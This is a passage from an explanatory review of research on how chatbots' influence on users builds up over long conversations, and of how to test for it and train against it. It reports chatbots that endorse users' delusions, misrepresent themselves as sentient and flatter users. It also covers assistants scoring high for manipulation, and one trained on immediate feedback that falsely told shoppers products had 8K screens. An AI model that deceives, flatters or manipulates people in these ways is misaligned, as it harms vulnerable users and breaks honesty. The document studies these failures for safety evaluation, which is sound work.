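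The team defined 28 codes for types of message and used a Gemini model to apply them. For each code, the model read a message and the three before it. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the human majority 78% of the time, but agreement on some codes was very poor. The model marked 15.5% of user messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of chatbot messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient.

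More than 70% of chatbot messages had at least one marker of sycophancy, but one of those markers is summarising what the user just said, which is also common in harmless conversations. The 37.5% of messages that attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas are better evidence of sycophancy.

Messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. The researchers say such messages could either prolong conversations or result from a user's deep involvement, and it isn't possible to tell which from the logs.

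### Who influences whom

In a delusional conversation, the user may be leading the chatbot, the chatbot may be leading the user, or each may simply be repeating itself. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate these influences, also using logs from 19 people, with 390,447 messages. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then modelled the log-odds of an endorsement in the next message:

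user's next message: α_H + β_CH z_CH + β_HH z_HH

chatbot's next message: α_C + β_HC z_HC + β_CC z_CC

H stands for the human and C for the chatbot, so CH is the chatbot's influence on the human. Each α is a baseline. Each z is a running total that jumps when the first party in the pair endorses a delusion, then fades at a constant rate each turn. Each β is the strength of its pathway. The estimates were as follows.

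| Pathway | Strength (β) | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated influence, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| User's own persistence | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's own persistence | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's effect on the chatbot was strong but brief, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but faded more slowly. The largest accumulated influence was the chatbot's on itself, as it tended to keep endorsing delusions once it had endorsed one. Starting from the statistical model's baseline rates, the chatbot's average influence on the user would raise the chance that a user's message endorses a delusion from about 5% to 7%. Its influence on itself would raise the chance that one of its own messages does so from about 7% to 19%.

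The fading rates also determine how much each influence can build up. If the chatbot endorses the delusion at every turn, its total effect on the user levels off at about 1.7 times the effect of one message, and its effect on its own later replies levels off at about 4.2 times. Mehta and colleagues therefore want evaluations to check whether a chatbot can recover after a bad reply. Training on conversation histories that the chatbot didn't produce may never teach it to do this.

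Removing the chatbot-to-user pathway made the model fit significantly worse. But with about 181,000 user messages, even a slight dependence would be statistically significant, so the size of the dependence is more informative. The evidence is also about timing, which doesn't prove causation. A user who has stopped sleeping may write more delusional messages and draw more of them from the chatbot, even if the chatbot didn't influence the user. Labelling errors could also mislead. The labeller missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters marked as delusional. If the chatbot echoed one of those, it would wrongly appear to have introduced the delusion.

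The model's main limitation for studying cumulative manipulation is its timescale. It assumes that every influence fades to nothing, with half-lives of under three turns. It can describe a self-reinforcing conversation that lasts an evening, but it has no separate term for a lasting change in what someone believes.

The logs are also self-selected, and no statistical model can correct for that. The researchers recruited people who reported harm, and Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The logs therefore can't show how common such spirals are, how many people had similar conversations without harm, or whether these 19 people would have become unwell anyway. They do show that chatbots repeatedly endorsed delusions in conversations with people in serious trouble, which is a fault even if it didn't cause the trouble.

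### Small effects on most people, or serious effects on a few

This evidence may mean that chatbots change most people slightly. The modest shifts in attachment that Kirk and colleagues found and the French results support this reading, and the null result for Replika is compatible with it. The evidence may also mean that most people are fine and a few are seriously harmed. This reading is supported mainly by the logs, and also by the heaviest users in Fang and colleagues' trial. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a scoping review, describes dependency-like use and the displacement of human contact as documented in some subgroups but not yet quantified as causal effects in the population.

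Both readings can be true, and the trials are only weak evidence against the second. Suppose a chatbot makes one person in 1,000 worse by three standard deviations, a drastic change, and doesn't affect anyone else. The average would change by only 0.003 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues' confidence interval for emotional health extends to −0.05, so as many as one person in 60 could have gotten that much worse.

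Fang and colleagues' participants also exchanged far fewer messages than the people in the logs. They exchanged roughly 300 each over the month, while the people in the logs averaged more than 20,000, though over longer periods. A null result at the lower level of use is weak evidence about the effects of much heavier use.

I think the trials make large average harm from a few minutes of use a day unlikely, at least over a month. They provide almost no evidence about rare, severe cases. Neither kind of study covers the case of the woman and her sister, because the woman's evening conversations are longer than a trial session and a loneliness scale would not detect her mistaken belief.

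### What a trial can detect

Larger trials would help, but the numbers grow quickly. At the same standard as before (80% power and 5% false alarms), detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups takes about this many people in each:

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.68 / d²

Detecting an effect of d = 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group, and detecting one half that size takes four times as many. Measuring people before and after multiplies the required number by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the two measurements. If r is 0.8, the 1,570 falls to about 565. A well-funded study could detect effects of this size.

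Rare harms are different. Suppose a harm strikes 1 person in 1,000 with one assistant and 2 in 1,000 with another. Then

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, n is about 23,500 per group, or 47,000 people in total, with roughly 24 expected cases in one group and 47 in the other. A trial as large as the French one would have about 6 expected cases against 12, and only about a 30% chance of detecting the doubling. Most trials are far smaller. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a meta-analysis, pooled three trials on loneliness with 95 people on each side. Its confidence interval ran from a benefit of 2.57 standard deviations to a harm of 1.23, partly because the trials disagreed.

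Even a trial with 47,000 people would compare only one pair of assistants. Each time a developer changes the training reward, there is a new assistant to test, and the reward may change many times before a month-long trial could finish. Some trials should not be run at all, because it would be unethical to provoke delusional episodes in order to study them, as Mehta and colleagues point out.

This is the practical reason to use simulation. A developer can start two copies of a simulated woman with the same confidence of 30 that her sister is malicious, give one a fair assistant and the other a slanted one, and simulate sixty evenings of conversation thousands of times. The developer can also include in every run a vulnerability that affects only one real person in 1,000. These simulations don't establish how a real woman would respond, but developers can check a simulator against some of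 the trials' results. For example, simulated users who talk to a very warm model for a month should find it less engaging by the end, as Kirk and colleagues' participants did.

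## Measuring build-up in a model's conversations

A developer can test whether training has made an assistant's influence build up by running the same test on the model before and after training. The tester chooses which parts of the user state to track, produces long conversations, scores them and compares them with a control. The results should include the slope, meaning how fast the scores change from turn to turn, because an average can hide a steady rise.

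### What to track

Most published tests score only the chatbot's replies. This makes sense because developers control the replies, but a slanted reply that the user dismisses may do no lasting harm. In the sister example, a test should also track the woman's confidence that her sister is malicious and the number of people she consults. If the woman is simulated, a tester can ask her about both after each session, in a separate exchange that neither she nor the chatbot remembers, since the questions might otherwise change her later answers. A tester who decides in advance what the sister did can also measure belief misalignment, the gap between what the user believes and what is true.

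In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) looked for build-up in the user's own messages. They built simulated users from the Reddit posts of 1,166 people who often wrote in forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and had them talk to three language models for 34 turns. A classifier scored every message from 0 to 1 for how much it resembled posts from those forums. The scores rose during these conversations, but stayed level or fell for simulated users built from people who didn't discuss mental health. However, the classifier was trained on posts labelled by forum, so it may detect the topic as much as the belief. For example, a user who wrote that she had begun to doubt the voices she heard might still get a high score.

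Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, tried to measure whether manipulation worked. They tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, scored each conversation for 15 manipulative strategies, and rated how well the simulated user kept an independent judgement. Independence ratings were lower where manipulation scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.89. GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations. When it rated an assistant as manipulative, it may also have been more likely to rate the user as giving in, so the correlation is weak evidence that the strategies would work on people. The scenarios also set the assistant's main objective through an instruction hidden from the user, so a high manipulation score may partly reflect obedience to that instruction.

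### Live conversations and replayed logs

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIM-VAIL, a test that uses live conversations with simulated users. In a live conversation, a warm reply can prompt a more dependent message, which can prompt a still warmer reply. SIM-VAIL pairs five psychological vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or insecure attachment, with six things a user might want, such as confirmation of a belief or someone to depend on, to make 30 simulated users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns.

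The simulated users in SIM-VAIL had instructions to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards a safety failure, so the results may overstate how badly chatbots behave with most vulnerable people.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 589 stretches of real conversation, mostly about 20 messages long, from the chat logs used in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*. The tested model received the original transcript up to a given user message and wrote a reply, which a judge scored. The researchers never added that reply to the conversation, so at the next user message the transcript still contained the original chatbot's words.

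Replay uses messages that real people wrote to a different chatbot. If a tester replays the woman's first forty evenings and lets a new assistant answer on the forty-first, the answer shows whether the new assistant goes along with a belief that the old one helped to create. It does not show whether the new assistant would have created that belief itself. Only a live test can measure build-up that the tested model causes.

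Replay is a good way to test whether a long history makes a model behave worse. When Moore and colleagues placed 350 more messages from the same conversation before the test items, the rate of failure to discourage self-harm in users who expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, every 100 extra messages added about 4 percentage points to the rate of delusion-linked replies, after adjusting for how often the original chatbot had behaved the same way earlier in the conversation.

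The original transcripts make a poor baseline, though, because the researchers picked stretches in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote at least 64% of the replies in those stretches. Delusion-linked behaviour appeared in 86.2% of the original replies but in only 50.3% when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same histories. Comparing GPT-5.4's 15.6% with the 86.2% would therefore overstate the improvement. The 50.3% is the fair baseline, and GPT-5.4 still does much better against it.

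Some live tests give the user a script, which removes part of their advantage over replay. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) moved every simulated user through four phases in 16 turns, from no distress to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. The user's wording responds to the chatbot, but the distress rises on schedule however good the chatbot's replies are. The fixed schedule makes models easy to compare, since they all face the same crisis at the same point, but it also means that the user's distress can't be used as an outcome measure.

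### Judges that are language models

People can't read thousands of long transcripts, so all of these tests use software to score them, usually a language model acting as a judge. In SIM-VAIL, the judge scored each turn and each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk. Its turn-level scores for concerning behaviour correlated with clinicians' ratings at 0.49, while two clinicians rating the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. By this measure, the judge is about as reliable as one clinician, but neither is very reliable.

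Averaging over hundreds of conversations reduces random errors but not consistent ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02 to 1.9 when Weilnhammer and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5, instead of Anthropic models, to play the user and judge Claude. The researchers note that this was still lower than the next-best chatbot's 3.02, but that score came from tests with the Anthropic models as user and judge.

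An error that varies with transcript length is worse for measuring build-up. A judge that becomes harsher as a conversation goes on will produce a slope where there is none, and one that becomes more lenient will hide a real slope. A tester can check for this by inserting the same harmless exchange at several points in a transcript and seeing whether its score changes.

How much the judge reads also matters. Lost in Delusion gave its judge each turn with at most three earlier ones. That is enough to detect a reply that confirms a delusion, but not an assistant's habit of taking the woman's side too often over sixty evenings.

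Scoring whole conversations doesn't automatically solve this. In SIM-VAIL, the whole-conversation score correlated at 0.87 with the average of the turn scores, so it was mostly another measure of the average. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which tested sycophancy in five-turn conversations, had the judge base its score on the worst moment. A model that flattered the user once would get the same score as one that flattered them just as much throughout, unless the repetition itself made the failure more serious.

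### What to use as a control

Testing the same chatbot with different simulated users shows who is at risk. SIM-VAIL's chatbots behaved less concerningly with simulated users who had no mental health problem. Aquilina and colleagues created 30 simulated people, each in two equally distressed versions, one with a delusion and one without. In the version with a delusion, three of the six models tested confirmed it to some degree in 53–61% of turns, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 5%. All six stayed below 6% in the version without a delusion, but this is partly by design, because a chatbot can hardly confirm a delusion that the user doesn't express. The rate at which models directed users to help is better evidence. Delusional framing cut that rate by a factor of up to 4.5, even though models recognised distress about equally often in both versions.

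A simulated user's beliefs can drift without any push from the assistant, so the tester has to run the same simulated user with a different assistant to measure what the tested one contributes. Suppose the simulated woman's confidence that her sister is malicious rises by 0.1 points an evening with a fair assistant, because the language model playing her tends to elaborate on a grievance, and by 0.5 points with the tested assistant. The tested assistant then accounts for 0.4 points an evening, or 24 of the 30 points she gains in sixty evenings.

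Weilnhammer and colleagues ran a version of this comparison within single conversations. They took the first reply that scored at least 7 for concern and continued the conversation once with that reply and once with a calmer rewrite. In 482 such pairs, the chatbot's replies over the next five turns scored about 0.4 points lower for concern after the rewrite, and the difference did not fade significantly. This is good evidence that a bad reply makes later ones worse. The result also fits Mehta and colleagues' estimate from real logs that a chatbot's largest accumulated influence was on itself. The experiment did not measure what the simulated user came to believe.

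Shimgekar and colleagues also varied the assistant. When they adjusted its replies based on the user's current score for delusion-related language, that score rose much less, so the rise did not come from the simulated users alone.

### Slope and average

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose two models each talk to the same simulated woman for sixty evenings. A judge scores each evening's replies from 0 to 10 for slant against her sister. The steady model scores 3 every evening. The rising model starts at 1 and climbs evenly to 5, so it also averages 3. Suppose also that the woman's confidence that her sister is malicious starts at 30 and rises by one sixth of a point for each point of slant.

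| | Steady model | Rising model |
|---|---|---|
| Average slant, evenings 1–60 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Slope of slant, per evening | 0 | 0.068 |
| Average slant, evenings 1–10 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Her confidence after evening 10 | 35 | 32 |
| Her confidence after evening 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Her confidence after evening 90, if the trend continues | 75 | 90 |

The average is the same for both models, and so is the woman's confidence on evening 60. But the rising model would look safer in a ten-evening test, even though it has done much more damage by evening 90.

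The slope of the reply scores isn't enough either. The steady model's replies never get worse, yet the woman's confidence rises by half a point every evening. A report therefore needs the average and slope of the reply scores and the slope of the user state, each compared with the control.

Testers usually estimate a slope by fitting a straight line to the scores. If s_t is the score at turn t, and t̄ and s̄ are the averages of the turn numbers and scores, the slope is

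b = Σ(t − t̄)(s_t − s̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

For T turns with independent random errors of standard deviation σ, its standard error is

SE(b) = σ / √(T(T² − 1) / 12)

Because the formula contains the cube of T, short conversations give very little information about slope. If σ is 2 points, sixty evenings give a standard error of 0.015, so the rising model's slope of 0.068 is detectable in a single trajectory. Ten evenings give a standard error of 0.22. A tester would need about 83 ten-evening trajectories to detect the same slope with the usual 80% power and 5% false-alarm rate, assuming the slope was present from the start. In practice, a tester would need more trajectories at either length, because trajectories also differ from one another.

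Published tests mostly use short conversations. CogManip's have four turns and Shimgekar and colleagues' study uses 34, while the logs of people who reported harm contain thousands of messages. A ten-turn test can catch a chatbot that goes wrong within an evening, but it provides very little evidence about a slant that takes two months to have an effect.

Within those limits, several tests found a rise. In SIM-VAIL, concerning behaviour increased with the number of turns, and it increased fastest with simulated users who had mania or psychosis. The conversations fell into four patterns: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation that persisted, and escalation followed by recovery. A straight line would describe the last pattern badly, so it helps to plot the scores as well as fit a slope.

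The rise in SIM-VAIL's scores is hard to interpret for two reasons. The simulated user was meant to provoke a failure, so the pressure it applied may have grown along with the chatbot's tendency to give in. Each conversation also stopped once the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed, so failed conversations tend to end on a bad turn. Scores could then appear to climb within those conversations even if failure were equally likely at every turn. Running every conversation to a fixed length avoids this second problem.

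In FIGS, where conversations have a fixed length, 94% of the sycophantic passages that the judge cited came after the first reply. A test of only first replies would miss these passages and the later violations in *EUDAIMONIA*. The figure is weaker evidence of gradual drift, because the simulated user follows a plan to increase pressure and a model can't abandon a position before it has taken one. The judge also quotes the clearest failure, which may come after the first one.

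### Tests that reward coldness

A test that counts only agreement would give a perfect score to an assistant that told the woman her sister probably had her reasons and ignored that the woman was hurt. Training against such a test would push the model towards that kind of reply.

Pulipaka and colleagues gave each conversation two scores. One covers sycophancy, such as giving way under pressure without new evidence. The other covers what they call calibrated validation, which is whether the model acknowledges what the user feels, describes it accurately and leaves personal decisions to the user. They tested eight models on 500 scenarios. With an ordinary system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), the models failed on sycophancy in 26% to 64% of the sycophancy scenarios. Seven of the eight failed on validation in under 6% of the scenarios designed to test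 it. The exception was Grok 4.6, which was the least sycophantic and by far the coldest.

The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell sharply in all eight, but validation failures increased. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its validation failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth did better overall. In the four models tested with it, sycophancy fell by about half or more, which was less than with the accuracy prompt, but validation failures did not increase. The researchers tuned the warmer prompt against their own scoring rules, so it might help less on other tests.

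Family and friends was the worst subject area for both kinds of failure, with an average sycophancy rate of 57%, compared with 30% for science and technology. The researchers suggest that pressure works best where the evidence is soft, as it is in family quarrels.

The researchers also checked whether the results depended on the model that played the user. They reran 100 scenarios of each kind with three tested models and three simulators, the strongest of which was GPT-6 Astra. Sycophancy rates changed little across simulators, staying between 38% and 42% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, between 67% and 72% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and between 57% and 64% for GLM 5.3. Validation failures rose steeply with the strongest simulator, from 17% to 42% for DeepSeek. In the cases the researchers examined, GPT-6 Astra kept returning to the user's hurt feelings, which made a detached reply more obviously inadequate.

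The stable sycophancy rates are reassuring, but with 100 scenarios, each rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. All three simulators also followed the same turn-by-turn plans for applying pressure, which may explain much of the agreement. Whether real people would apply the same pressure is a separate question.

A single conversation is an unreliable test of a model. When the researchers ran the same sycophancy scenarios three times, only 49% to 62% of the scenarios gave the same pass or fail result each time, depending on the model. Overall pass rates varied by only 3 to 5 points, so testers should compare rates over many conversations before and after training.

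### What developers report about their own models

AI companies describe their safety tests in system cards, which they publish when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on emotional reliance in users under 18. The tests draw on difficult examples from real use, and OpenAI warns that the scores don't show how often problems occur in ordinary conversations. OpenAI introduced its emotional reliance test in October 2025, using language models to grade whether a reply breaks its policy on unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The share of replies that pass can show that a model rarely encourages dependence outright, but not whether a user becomes more dependent over many acceptable replies.

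OpenAI also tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, and Astra improved on these as well. The model has to recognise a pattern across messages, as a check for cumulative manipulation would, but the pattern is in the user's intentions rather than the model's influence.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did better than Claude Opus 5 in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons, worse in those about surveillance and influence operations, and about the same in those about mental health. In the influence operations conversations, the user asks for help manipulating others, so those results don't show whether Claude manipulates the user.

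In an earlier test that comes closer to the problem, Anthropic had newer Claude models continue real conversations about mental health struggles from the middle, to see whether they could correct course after a conversation had drifted somewhere concerning. Users had shared these conversations through Anthropic's feedback button. This is a form of replay, so it measures recovery from another model's mistakes, not build-up that the tested model causes.

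Both companies have released newer flagship models since publishing these cards, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic published a research paper on 13 November 2026 arguing that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real use and calling for tests that follow a conversation as it develops.

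## Choosing what to reward in multi-turn training

A developer who can measure how influence builds up still has to decide what training should reward. Rewarding task success, an obvious choice for long conversations, can miss this influence. In the sister example, the woman might ask for help with a message to her sister, and a judge could check whether the message is clear and says what she wanted to say. The judge takes her request as given, but what she wants to say on evening 60 depends on what she has come to believe by then. A fair assistant and a slanted one could therefore both get full marks.

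Rewarding task success can also favour manipulation. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani and colleagues trained a small model to play a car dealer, with the sale price as the reward. A high price earned the same reward whether the dealer bargained honestly or misled the customer. Researchers have tried at least five other reward signals that cover more than one reply, but most measure only the later effects that their designers thought to score.

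### Tracing a result to the replies that caused it

When a reward comes late, the developer has to work out which replies led to it, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose a developer scores each series of sixty evenings once, at the end, and gives a lower score the more convinced the woman has become that her sister is malicious. The crudest method gives all sixty replies the same credit. Training then discourages the fair replies in a bad series along with the slanted ones, and it takes many series to separate them.

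Small early pushes are the hardest to detect. Suppose one slanted reply raises her confidence by 0.5 points, while chance events move it up or down every evening, giving the final figure a standard deviation of 10 points. If training accounts for her confidence just before the reply, only later chance events obscure the reply's effect. By the earlier formula for comparing two groups, detecting a push on the last evening then takes about 105 series with the push and 105 without, while detecting the same push on the third evening takes about 6,100 of each.

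The usual remedy is a critic, a second model that predicts how a conversation will turn out. It estimates some or all of these quantities:

Q(s, a) = expected total reward after giving reply a to history s, if the policy writes the rest

V(s) = average of Q(s, a) over the replies the policy might give

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage, A, is the credit for one reply. It is positive if the reply leads to a better result than the policy's usual replies to the same history.

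Many training algorithms assign credit to each token (a word or part of a word). *Turn-PPO* (2025) instead treats a whole turn as one action, and reports more stable training than with standard PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that uses a critic. Rewarding intermediate turns can also help. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025), a model called a search tool and then answered a question. When each turn received its own credit, the model learned to call the tool successfully every time, and training was steadier than with a reward for the final answer alone. But the researchers had a rule for what makes a good tool call, and there is no such rule for how sympathetic a reply about a family quarrel should be.

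*SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) let the critic, but not the policy, see the reference solution to each task. The policy had up to ten rounds to find out what Python function a simulated colleague wanted, and it succeeded if its code passed ten hidden tests. The trained policy succeeded on 40.4% of tasks, compared with 34.4% for a method without a critic and 31.2% when the critic couldn't see the solution.

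A developer could do the same in the sister example. If the simulation makes the woman's complaint justified on thirty of the sixty evenings, the developer can give the critic a list of those thirty. The critic can then credit agreement on those evenings and penalise it on the others, which a rater with only the transcript can't do. A real quarrel may have no equivalent of the reference solution.

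### Preferences between whole conversations

In 2024, Shani and colleagues introduced Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which learns from comparisons between complete conversations. At each step, the current policy holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates the probability that one is better. A critic then estimates how likely each reply is to lead to a conversation that wins:

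Q(x, y) = E[ P(final conversation ≻ π′) − α × (later departure from the starting model) | x, y ]

Here x is the history, y is the reply, and π′ is the policy that produces the competing conversation, which in practice is the current policy itself. The constant α sets the penalty for departing from the starting model, μ. The update makes replies with a high Q more probable:

π_new(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)^(αη) × π_old(y | x)^(1 − αη) × e^(ηQ(x, y))

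where η is the step size. In an idealised setting, Shani and colleagues prove that this process converges to a policy that no other policy beats, once the penalty is included. Unlike Bradley–Terry training, MTPO doesn't assume that every conversation has a single score.

In the teacher and student conversations, the better of two MTPO variants beat a model trained on single replies in 72% of comparisons when both had 770 million parameters, and in more than 90% when both had 3 billion. The judge of the single replies had instructions to consider their effect on the overall conversation, but these evidently didn't make up for not seeing the rest of it.

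Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the training preferences and also judged these final comparisons, so the result shows that the policy learned Gemini's preferences, not that students learned more. Gemini's instructions listed features of a good lesson "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic", such as clarity, enthusiasm and encouraging questions. So a preference between whole conversations can still depend mostly on the model's manner.

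Whether this signal would detect the woman's drift depends on what the readers see besides the transcript. They would have a better chance of rejecting the slanted series if they knew what the sister had done and saw the woman's confidence and the number of people she consults, both at the start and at the end.

### A learned estimate of how the conversation will end

*Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, uses an estimate of Q as the reward model for single replies. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) describes what appears to be the same method in more detail and calls it IterPO.

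A company deploys its current model, logs conversations for days or weeks, and records how each one ended. For the reply at turn t, it computes the return

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r is the reward at each turn and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. The company then trains a reward model to predict G_t from the history and the reply, much as it would train one to predict a rater's score. This gives an estimate of Q. Ordinary single-turn RLHF makes replies with a high Q more probable, and the company deploys the new model and repeats the cycle.

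This works because of the policy improvement theorem. Suppose that, for every history, the new policy's replies have an average Q at least as high as the old policy's. Then using the new policy for the first reply and the old one for the rest can't lower the expected return. Using the new policy for the second reply as well can't lower it either, and the same holds for every later reply. The guarantee depends on an accurate Q, so the company has to estimate Q again after each round, because the old estimate applies only when the old policy writes the rest of the conversation.

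IterPO needs no user simulator during training, so the reward could come from a survey of actual users a month later. That makes it attractive to anyone worried about slow influence. Jiang and colleagues tested it in six negotiation games, with a second language model in place of users. Over four rounds of 400 conversations each, IterPO got the best result of seven training methods in five games. Compared with training on each turn separately, it raised the average return from 0.58 to 0.70 in a game about dividing items and from 0.54 to 0.55 in price haggling, but lowered it slightly in one game.

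In two of the games, the models learned to reveal their own private values less often and to make more use of what the other side had disclosed. The researchers didn't reward these ordinary bargaining tactics directly. The models learned them because they were rewarded for getting a good deal for their own side. If the reward is a purchase, or the woman's return the next evening, Q will be higher for any reply that makes that outcome more likely, whether or not the reply is manipulative. A longer horizon may itself create an incentive to manipulate.

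This signal would therefore detect the woman's drift only if the recorded outcome included it. Even then, a late penalty would barely affect the value assigned to early replies. Jiang and colleagues set γ to 0.9 per turn, so with one reply an evening, a penalty on evening 60 would count for only 0.9^59, or about 0.2% of its full value, on the first evening. The estimate of Q is also reliable only for replies similar to those in the logs. If every logged assistant sided with the woman, the company would have little evidence of how an even-handed one would have affected her. Jiang and colleagues suggest widening the data by having the deployed model randomly vary its tone, emoji use and length, but it would be much harder to justify randomly varying how much it favors one side of a family quarrel with real users.

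### Scoring a reply by simulated continuations

With a user simulator, a developer can test a reply by continuing the conversation from it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, call the resulting score a multiturn-aware reward:

MR(m) = E[ R*(conversation so far + reply m + simulated continuation) ]

For each candidate reply, the system simulates several continuations of up to w further turns, scores each resulting conversation with R*, and averages the scores. Training then favours the replies with the highest averages. R* is task success plus a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

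The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way on writing, coding and mathematics. In simulated tests, the strongest trained version reached 16.5% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 12.5% for the best-known alternative, prompting the model to ask questions. In document editing, the trained version raised the engagement rating from 62 to 92 out of 100.

They also asked 201 people to write a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. Training increased satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Ratings of the original model fell between turns 6 and 9, while ratings of the trained one rose over time. One participant complained that the original "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". A fair assistant might also ask the woman questions instead of agreeing with her, so looking ahead could reduce some slant even without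 a penalty for manipulation.

However, R* does not measure what the user believes. An assistant that took the woman's side could score well on her letter and on engagement. The method would detect the drift in her beliefs only if the developer added a measure of her confidence to R*.

With that addition, simulated continuations would make credit assignment much easier. Two continuations can start with the same simulated woman on the same evening and differ only in the reply, so nothing earlier can explain a difference between them. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions, detecting a 0.5-point push takes about 310 continuations per reply if each runs for two more evenings, no matter how early the push comes. Training can also pool evidence from similar replies.

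A short window misses delayed effects, though. A remark on the third evening might lead the woman to skip her sister's birthday on the twentieth. Wu and colleagues tried windows of one to three turns and found that longer ones generally helped, but they settled on two to limit computation. The estimates are also only as good as the simulator, because a simulated user may react to a remark in ways no real person would.

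### Feedback after the consequences

The woman may rate an assistant highly because she expects its advice to work. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that feedback on the spot rewards a model for creating such expectations, whether or not they are correct. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, collects feedback only after the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. If U is the benefit to the user and s is the state of the world, the two kinds of feedback estimate different values:

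foresight value = E[ U ], with s drawn from what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = E[ U ], with s drawn from a simulation that hasn't read the conversation

The assistant can raise the foresight value by misleading the user about s, but not the hindsight value, because nothing it tells the user changes the simulation's model of the world. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant can't skew it in its own favor.

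In the main experiment, an assistant advised shoppers on three products whose features only it knew. Each shopper had a requirement, such as an 8K screen, and chose one product or none. Llama-3.1-70B played the shopper and simulated the outcome. It also compared pairs of conversations, either straight after the decision or after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the actual benefit to shoppers fell below zero. In one example, the trained assistant falsely told a shopper that two products had 8K resolution.

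Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of trained assistant on 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Immediate ratings were almost the same for the two assistants, so a developer could not have used them to identify which one was misleading people. This is the most direct experimental support for waiting before asking for feedback. However, the participants read pre-written replies in ten scenarios, and the researchers assigned the requirements each participant had.

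Liang and colleagues' formula holds the user's preferences constant, which suits shopping much better than a family quarrel. A shopper who needed an 8K screen before the conversation still needs one afterwards, but the woman may no longer want to make peace after sixty evenings. Hindsight can correct a mistaken prediction, but it doesn't undo a change in what she wants, so if she gives feedback then, she may be quite content with the rift.

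The outcome can also mislead. If she skips the birthday and the sister turns cold, the assistant seems to have been right in that simulated future. An outside evaluator would do better to compare two simulated futures for the same woman, one with each assistant. The evaluator could judge them by what she wanted on the first evening, but that would penalise an assistant that had helped her change her mind for good reasons.

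With hindsight, an evaluator would detect the drift if it led to consequences the evaluator recognised as bad, but could miss a false belief that never led to visible trouble. Liang and colleagues say that long, multi-stage situations will need more adaptive simulation.

### The gap between belief and truth

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, score what the listener comes to believe. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The house has several features that are either present or absent, such as a garage, and φ records the truth about each as 1 or 0. A language model estimates the buyer's belief b in each feature before the conversation and after the seller's last message. Belief misalignment is

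(1/n) × ( |φ − b_after| − |φ − b_before| )

where |φ − b| is the gap summed over all the features and n is the number of messages from the seller. A positive value means that the buyer has moved away from the truth.

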